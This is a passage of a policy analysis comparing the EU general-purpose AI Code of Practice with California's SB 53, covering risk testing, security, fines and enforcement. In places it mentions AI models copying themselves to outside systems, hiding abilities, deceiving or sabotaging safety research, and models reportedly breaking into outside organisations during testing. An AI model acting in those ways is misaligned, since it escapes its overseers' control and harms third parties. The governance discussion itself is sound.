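Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises. The Act doesn't specify which hacking test to run or which result is too dangerous.

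The code supplies much of this detail. Zacherl (2025) helped to draft it and reproduces the full text in *Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. That chapter consists of ten commitments, divided into more detailed measures. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories that follow the code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in another way. But following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

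The company's framework is the third layer. A signatory must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of approving it internally. Unlike the public authority in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, the Office does not have to approve the framework, though it can object later. In California, breaching such a framework is an offence in itself, but in the EU the Commission has to show that the company broke the Act.

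### Cyber offence, from first scenario to final report

The code gives signatories more choice at some stages than at others. A signatory about to release a model with some skill at breaking into computers, for example, must assess this danger, because cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must examine. The code defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automating the search for software flaws. The other three risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

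The company then writes scenarios of how an attack might happen, and decides how many to write and in how much detail. When testers try to get the best performance out of the model, they must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenarios. A company that imagines only a lone amateur can therefore run weaker tests than one that imagines a professional gang.

The rules on testing are stricter. To prevent careless hacking tests, the code says testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for repeated runs, and engineers who can fix software bugs that make the model look less capable than it is. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. Qualified outsiders must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody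 suitable. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The company has the most freedom when it decides how much risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's abilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, but it chooses where the tiers lie. One signatory might require stronger protection before releasing a model that can find unknown flaws in common software. Another might not require it until the model can break into a well-defended network without help. The same model could then be acceptable at one company and unacceptable at the other while both follow the code. Each company must justify its tiers and add a safety margin for errors in testing and for abilities that improve later. The code says this margin must be "appropriate" but gives no number.

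After that judgement, the code again sets firm requirements. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and where necessary hold it back or withdraw it. The Seoul commitments contained a similar promise, but there was no authority to check it.

Safeguards against misuse are largely the company's choice. The code suggests filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse requests, or limiting access to vetted users, and it requires the safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The rules on theft are much more prescriptive. At a minimum, the company must protect the model's weights from insiders and from a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company decides whether to plan for a foreign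 intelligence service based on which attackers it expects. The code also lists specific measures, such as 256-bit encryption, a register of every device that stores the weights, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside systems. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

This combination gives small or unusual companies a workable default without forcing everyone to use the same technology. But the security commitment has a large exemption. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little from stealing it. Unless closed models improve as fast as open ones, the exemption will cover more of them over time.

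The results go into a Model Report, which the company must send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would no longer be true. It also describes its tests and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This partly reduces the information asymmetry, because officials can judge the tests for themselves instead of relying only on the company's conclusions. But they may not see the material in time to prevent a mistake. The code has no approval stage before release, and the Office can let a company that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first. Because the report is due when a model goes on the market, there is also a gap for models that companies use only internally.

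Signatories must keep monitoring the model after release. They generally update the report every six months for their most capable models. A company has five days to tell the Office after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

### Who wrote it and who signed

Nine independent experts led the three working groups that wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper defined frontier models, was one of the vice-chairs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported nearly 1,000 participating stakeholders in March 2025, and NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* reported more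 than 1,400 for the final version. Companies, civil society groups and other experts commented on the drafts but did not write them.

The final text followed drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields (2025). The list of compulsory risks became shorter. The first draft included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research as separate entries. The final version treats a model that creates or improves other models without human direction as one possible source of loss of control, and discrimination only as an example that companies must consider when they look for further risks. This may be a concession, or an attempt to keep to the Act's definition, under which a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced abilities, since discrimination by software does not require a frontier model. Comparing the drafts cannot establish whose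 arguments led to a change.

By August 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller European firms. None was a Chinese developer. The Safety and Security chapter probably concerns only a few of the 21, since its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies worldwide would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

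Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by Article 55. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes guidelines in which the Commission expects companies that have not signed to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. The code can therefore serve as the standard of comparison even for a company that rejected it. Under the guidelines, these companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. A company that objects to particular terms may still prefer this extra scrutiny to signing.

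### The argument over industry's role

The best argument for involving developers is that some of the code's requirements would be hard to write without experience of testing frontier models. An official who has never run a hacking test may not think to ask whether the model failed because of a bug or because it refused the task, and the code covers both. It also lets a company use an alternative method if it works at least as well as the listed one. These details do not prove that companies supplied the knowledge, because academics and government testers also run such tests, but without the companies the drafters would have had fewer people to ask.

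The danger is that companies also know which requirements would burden them most and can concentrate their objections on those. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that developers' wide discretion and industry's part in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Yet they also find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the code, which industry helped to shape, requires extensive measures against it.

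The code also includes several terms that a company would be unlikely to volunteer. A signatory must give outside evaluators free access to its most capable released model, and it cannot retaliate against them for publishing what they find, provided they follow certain rules. In most cases it can delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A fixed limit like this would also be valuable to the American and British testing institutes. Large signatories must also make someone outside research and product development responsible for monitoring risk, or divide those duties in another suitable way.

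The drafters needed companies to sign, which gave the companies some bargaining power. American officials had the same problem with their voluntary testing scheme in 2026. But a developer that rejects the European code must still satisfy the Act, and the Commission judges whether it has. The drafters therefore had more room to insist on terms that companies disliked than they would have had with a purely voluntary scheme.

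Industry's influence may matter more after the drafting, because many of the code's standards depend on what developers do. The code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so if they all settle for weak tests, those tests become best practice. For the main steps, such as model evaluation and risk modelling, the code sets a higher bar, the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. A university laboratory that invents a better hacking test could therefore raise the standard for every signatory, if the AI Office notices the test and insists on it.

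The chairs and vice-chairs doubted that the Office had the capacity to notice new developments at the frontier of AI. In a statement that Zacherl published with the code, they wrote that following the frontier was "nobody's job" there, and recommended creating a unit to do it. They also wanted the Commission to review the code regularly, for example every two years.

### Narrowing the choices after signature

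Signatories agreed to interpret the Safety and Security chapter in line with any guidance the AI Office gives on the Act. The Office can therefore reduce their freedom without redrafting the code. It does some of this through the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs.

On 17 July 2026 the Taskforce discussed the marginal-risk clauses that let a developer point to a rival's equally risky model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin (2026) reports that the Office also attached strict requirements on evidence and procedure.

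Such a clause lets risk accumulate because each release becomes the starting point for the next. If every developer promises not to add more than 10 per cent to the risk that existing models already pose, and each new model adds 9 per cent, the total risk almost doubles after eight releases, although every developer has kept its promise. The code calls for each company to justify its limits but does not specify whether it may measure risk against what competitors have released. The Office's answer rules out routine use of the argument but does not define what counts as exceptional.

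That question is relevant to Anthropic, whose revised policy on pausing relies on similar reasoning about competitors. CADE doesn't name a company in its account, so it isn't clear whether the Office had this policy in mind. But Anthropic has also accepted a code that forbids it to proceed with a model if it finds the risks unacceptable. The Office can ask how Anthropic reconciles its policy with the code.

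The same meeting dealt with monitoring after release, which the code requires. The code lists a dozen or so possible methods, from rewarding people who report flaws to analysing logs in ways that protect users' privacy. The AI Office explained how analysing real use could add to the tests that companies run before release. For cyber offence, a company could find in its logs that users had combined several harmless-looking requests into an attack that no tester had tried. Digital Magazin describes this analysis as a new requirement for companies, while CADE mentions only a presentation on what it can contribute. A company that ignores the suggestion would probably still face questions about why. Blankenburg's objection to Teubner, that procedural rules tend to bring substantive ones with them, fits this process quite well.

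### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. During that year it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office discusses risk work with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes these talks as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says they continue.

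When dialogue fails, the Office can now demand documents and access to a model for its own tests, and can order a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These steps resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with exclusion from the market at the top.

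The Commission used the first of these formal powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August, while Mondaq (2026) dates them to 29 August. The larger set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The other set concerned safety and security and went to some developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital, citing Euractiv, writes that the Commission left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them. In both cases, the Commission sent formal requests mainly to companies it knew less about.

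The safety questions cover what companies do as well as what they document. Officials asked how companies protect their models and data centres from theft by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. They also asked what access outside evaluators receive and what companies do with their recommendations. A company can promise in its framework to consider an evaluator's advice, but when officials ask how it followed up, it has to describe actual decisions. Inventing an answer is risky, because a false or misleading reply can itself lead to a fine of up to the same maximum.

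The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and none had replied by publication. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered* (2026), officials confirmed recent contacts with Anthropic and OpenAI about the cybersecurity risks of their models but did not confirm whether either had received a formal request. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. If the replies are inadequate, the Office can then test a model itself.

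Whether it can do so for several companies at once depends on its staffing. When the code was finished, its chairs and vice-chairs wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Shortly before the new powers took effect, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In a report carried by KIRO 7 at the end of July, the Associated Press said that another 38 people were joining to monitor AI companies. If all 38 were additional to the 140 and worked on safety, the Office would have 78 safety staff and 178 staff in total, still short of both targets. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, also found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models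 by 2030.

If 78 people supervised 15 companies, each company would have about five people overseeing it, which is far more attention than American fish processors got from their yearly inspection. But the chairs and vice-chairs warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the 10^25 threshold, and urged the Commission to raise it or add a test based on ability. Otherwise officials would spend their time on models well behind the frontier.

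### What a fine can change

A company that considers only fines again has reason to comply when *p* × *F* ≥ *c*. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million. If isolating its hacking tests properly would cost €12 million, the fine makes this worthwhile once *p*, the chance of detection and punishment, reaches 2 per cent.

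Delaying a release costs much more than equipment. Suppose outside evaluators need four more weeks with a model, and each week of delay costs the company €60 million in sales. The precaution then costs €240 million, and *p* has to reach 40 per cent before it is worth the money. That assumes the maximum fine, but the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If the company expects to pay a quarter of the maximum, or €150 million, the isolation work is worth the money once *p* reaches 8 per cent, but the delay costs more than the fine even if the company is certain to be caught.

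The €15 million figure applies to a small developer, because it exceeds 3 per cent of any turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million could lose 7.5 per cent of it, a much larger share than its big competitor would. Yet secure test environments are still expensive for a small company. If the same isolation work costs it €12 million, *p* has to be 80 per cent.

The chance of detection, *p*, also differs between duties. It is high for missing documents, because the Office will know if a Model Report never arrives. It is much lower for a test that engineers ran carelessly but described well. The random samples and the Office's power to run its own evaluations should raise *p* somewhat for such tests, but a company that considers only the fine will still find it safer to neglect the test than the report, which gives it an incentive for symbolic compliance.

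Losing the European market is a stronger threat. If the large developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a three-month withdrawal costs it €1 billion, and a 24 per cent chance of that would justify the four-week delay. But a withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model, and KIRO 7 reports that large fines on American technology companies have already irritated President Trump. A developer may therefore reasonably guess that the Commission would order a withdrawal only after a very serious failure.

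### Evidence of change inside companies

There is little public evidence that signatories have changed what their engineers do. The European Commission writes that its dialogues aim to improve how companies assess and reduce risks, and that most of the relevant developers are implementing the code. It gives no example of a company adding a test or postponing a release. The companies' documents are easier to track, but they also have gaps. When METR examined frameworks in December 2025, four months after the duties took effect, xAI's still lacked conditions for halting development and a schedule for tests, both of which the code requires signatories to address. However, the code lets companies publish a summary, so xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version.

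At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing, days after OpenAI reported that its own models had hacked another company. Both companies had signed the code a year earlier, and it lists isolated environments among its security measures. Signing the code therefore did not guarantee adequate isolation. The code may still have led the companies to improve their test environments, but outsiders cannot tell, because they do not know what the companies would have built without it.

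Better evidence should already exist in the assessments that the code requires. Each signatory must assess its framework at least once a year after a model goes on sale, record every instance in which it did not follow the framework, and explain why. If it expects to fall short again, it must write a plan to fix the problem. A series of these assessments would show whether engineers were following the framework more closely over time. Companies do not have to publish the assessments, and the code requires them to send them to the AI Office only if the office asks.

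## California's law binding developers to their own frameworks

California has made each company's own safety framework the legal standard. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, a large developer must write a framework, publish it and follow it. If it doesn't, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no public authority approves the rules first.

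### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and his veto led to a working group of experts. In 2025, the legislature left some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047 out of SB 53, including a duty to build in a full shutdown, which critics had called technically infeasible. Legislators also dropped a plan to let the Attorney General write rules under the new law. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the Act's definitions each year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

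The experts' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), built its principles around "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The approach also responds to a timing problem. A rule written too early may lock an ineffective precaution into law, but waiting for better knowledge leaves people exposed. Disclosure under SB 53 should give legislators evidence for later rules.

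How much verification the Act provides is debatable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers' tips or the Attorney General's suspicions. The Act's text largely supports this objection, since it gives no agency a specific power to inspect a developer, test a model or order an audit.

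### What the Act requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by moving work out of the original training run. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

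A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the way it makes sure that staff follow these procedures. The Act does not set a minimum standard for any of the ten. A company that plans to have outsiders assess every model and one that plans to do so occasionally can both meet the duty to describe their approach, and the Act then requires each to do what it wrote.

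These provisions concern "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading its developer's control. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Helping a gang plan a cyberattack does not clearly meet this definition, though the European code treats such help as part of cyber offence.

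When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outsiders took part, and what else the company did to fulfil its framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

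For models that a company uses only internally, the Act goes further than the European code. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. The public will not see these summaries, because the Act exempts them from the state's public records law. Officials see only a summary of an assessment that the company designed, so the company still knows much more than they do even when it complies fully.

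Employees are the most promising source of information about hidden conduct, such as a skipped test. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee who sues shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

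The Act's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but they have weaker protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. Many dangers will fall into that category because the Act lets each company set its own standard.

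Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the two laws as harmonised, with the same core duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. New York's penalties for repeat violations are higher, at up to $3 million (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that New York exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

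### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the Act came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. A model that is good at breaking into computers would also be better able to get around its developer's controls.

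The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had not kept to this. The model had reached the high level, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, it had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It therefore considered the safeguards unnecessary and said it was confident that it had complied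 with SB 53.

The two sides disagreed about both what the framework meant and what the model could do. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework documents did not look ambiguous to him. On the model's abilities, the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. So even if its reading of the text was right, whether it had complied depended on a capability it could measure only indirectly.

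OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes taken the more cautious approach of treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it instead treated the autonomy capability as absent because its tests had not demonstrated it. Either approach can be reasonable, since safeguards also have drawbacks, but OpenAI alone made the choice that determined whether the safeguards applied.

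The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could not itself sue under the Act, which allows private suits only by whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

Still, the complaint shows that publication makes breaches easier to detect when they are visible on paper. An outside group compared OpenAI's framework with its safety report and found an apparent mismatch within days, without any access to the company. Publication would not have helped if OpenAI had claimed to apply the safeguards and its engineers had left them out.

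### A text that the company writes, interprets and amends

If the Attorney General sued, a court would decide what the framework meant, and the Act does not require judges to accept the company's reading. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but the Act doesn't specify whether they should treat a safety framework the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

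Good faith is only a partial defence. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI could use this exception to defend its statement that it had complied. The exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so a company that misread its own framework in good faith could still be liable for breaking it.

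The uncertainty gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts at a hacking test, anyone with the results can tell whether the promise applies. If it instead promises them once a model gives attackers "substantial" help, the Attorney General needs an expert to argue that the help was substantial, and the company will have its own expert to argue otherwise.

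In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found that companies repeatedly removed figures of this kind from their thresholds when revising their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold for AI research as speeding up progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The revised version compared it only with "historical rates". DeepMind may have had good technical reasons, such as doubts about whether a doubling could be measured, but the new wording would be harder to enforce.

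A company can also avoid a breach by changing its framework first. SB 53 lets a large developer revise its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The justification doesn't have to convince anyone. Read literally, the Act would let a company drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new framework almost a month later. The Attorney General could reply that a developer has to follow the version it has published, and the transparency report due at release would make a hidden change awkward to explain. OpenAI could most simply have avoided its dispute by clarifying the sentence before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

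Developers must justify changes to their frameworks, but their justifications may not tell readers what changed. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether each company's account of a revision identified the changes. In the eight revisions that came with an account, companies did not mention 30 per cent of the material changes. For another 34 per cent, they named the commitment or the general type of commitment but not how it had changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

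Zhu found no account of the changes in four revisions, all by xAI. One of these, with 44 material changes, appeared in June 2026, after the Act took effect. Zhu does not allege a violation, and defines material change in terms of single commitments, whereas the Act refers to modifications of the framework as a whole. But if xAI met the Act's revenue test and the changes were material in the legal sense, it had to publish a justification.

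These percentages are less certain than they look. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first coding and the reliability checks, and the documents included Anthropic's own frameworks. No other person coded the documents independently. The models' codes matched well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had fully announced them.

### What a $1 million penalty can change

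The penalty is far too small to make a company delay an important release. Suppose a week of delay costs a developer $60 million in sales, comparable to the figure in the European example. If the company is certain that the Attorney General will catch it and obtain the full $1 million, then *p* × *F* is $1 million, less than the sales lost in three hours of delay. A four-week delay costs $240 million. Fines alone would justify that delay only if it prevented 240 separate violations, each certain to bring the maximum penalty. If the chance of detection and punishment were 10 per cent, it would have to prevent 2,400.

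The Act doesn't say how to count violations. A release without a promised safeguard might be a single violation, or one for each day the model remains available. Nolan writes that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on the breach's severity and duration. Even a $1 million fine for each of 28 days would total $28 million, less than four days of lost sales. New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations makes little difference.

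A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of about $600 million under the European rules, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. At a turnover of $500 million, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, the European maximum would be only about 15 times California's.

The Californian penalty works better for duties that are cheap to fulfil. If a transparency report costs $200,000 to prepare, the fine makes it worthwhile once *p* reaches 20 per cent. Anyone can see when a report is missing, so *p* should be well above that. On these figures, a company that considers only the fine would publish its documents on time but would not postpone a launch to do what it promised in them. A lawsuit might cost the company more than the fine, because customers and investors would hear the state's evidence, but the extra cost is hard to estimate without any judgments under the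 Act.

### Do companies promise less when the promise binds them?

A company has a reason to remove a promise from its framework if it may later want to break it, but the small fine weakens that reason. If a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it will break a promise, the expected fine for one violation is at most $300,000, which is little to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more. OpenAI also uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its framework under the European code, so any caution in the wording could just as easily be due to the much larger European fines.

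OpenAI and Anthropic keep the document that binds them in California separate from their older voluntary policies. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary. A company may therefore be able to drop a voluntary promise without violating its SB 53 framework, though it would still have to describe its risk management truthfully.

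OpenAI kept the basic test for biological and chemical weapons from its voluntary policy. The test is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

The clauses on safeguards for hacking ability differ more. As Nolan describes it, the Preparedness Framework ties specific safeguards against misbehaviour to the high cybersecurity level. The Frontier Governance Framework has a comparable middle tier, for models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, but its section on safety mitigations ties no specific safeguard to it. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Under this wording, the Midas Project would have had to show that OpenAI's safeguards were inappropriate, which is much harder than showing that one was missing.

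OpenAI's two documents also differ in scope. The voluntary policy applies regardless of the computing power used in training, while the legal one covers only models that meet the Californian or European definition. When models are used internally, the legal document applies "in some cases" to risks from models that circumvent oversight. SB 53 gives circumvention as one example of the internal risks a framework must address, so OpenAI's wording seems narrower than the Act's.

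Anthropic's case is more mixed. Anthropic said much of its compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and the document covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. When the company rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document, according to Zhu. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the move. If the compliance document is the one Anthropic must follow under SB 53, the law now backs a promise that used to be voluntary.

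Changes to Anthropic's binding compliance framework are also harder to follow than changes to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has published marked-up comparisons for five revisions of the voluntary policy, though not for the large one in February. The compliance framework has a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, which is more than SB 53 requires. But Anthropic withdrew the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so outsiders cannot check the list against them. SB 53 requires a company to publish its current framework but not to keep old versions online.

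These comparisons show that companies make some vaguer promises in the documents that bind them, but not that the law caused this. Zhu found that companies were already loosening their policies before the Act took effect. In revisions completed before January 2026, 78 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72 per cent in later revisions. Anthropic's October 2024 revision, almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53, loosened or moved 47 of the 57 commitments it materially changed.

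The small fall after January 2026 doesn't show that the law helped, either. Each period had only six revisions, the mix of companies differed, and some companies may have changed their policies early because they knew the law was coming. Relocated commitments count as weaker in these figures, even if they ended up in a binding document, but leaving them out barely changes the overall share. The frameworks also gained 52 new commitments in the earlier revisions and 121 in the later ones, but Meta added 57 of those 121, and a new commitment may be trivial.

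Companies may also loosen promises for reasons unrelated to the law. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. Competition, which Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause, would lead companies to loosen promises even in a state with no AI law.

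The law may have little effect on the companies that were already doing the most on safety. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The law's effect should be easier to see in developers that had weak frameworks, or none, before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it was too early to assess in detail how such laws affect companies' risk management, and most evidence since then concerns documents rather than engineering work.

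### Problems in implementation

In November 2026, a little over a year after Newsom signed the Act, Singer and colleagues supported its general approach and called it a critical first step. But they said California still had to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. Some of the people involved now work for organisations with a stake in those decisions. Two of the writers have moved, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Michael Chen to the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has moved to OpenAI.

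Deciding which developers to cover is difficult because computing power and revenue are only rough signs of danger. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes "large" in January 2027. A well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and no sales would not need a framework. It would still have to report incidents to the state and publish a basic transparency report, but the Act's civil penalty applies only to large developers. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on these definitions by 1 January 2027, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

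The right amount of detail in a framework is just as hard to settle. A short framework gives the Attorney General little to enforce. A long one with exact tests and figures is easier to check, but it may become outdated within months and gives the company more promises it could break. The Act gives no agency the power to write rules on what frameworks must contain, so officials can't require every company to follow a template. They could indicate what they expect through guidance or the cases they choose to bring, but either would take expertise that the state is still building.

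Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen the network of people and organisations that can evaluate models. Without these evaluators, the state can compare a company's documents with one another but has few ways to check them against the model. Eight days after the study came out, Newsom published expert recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported.

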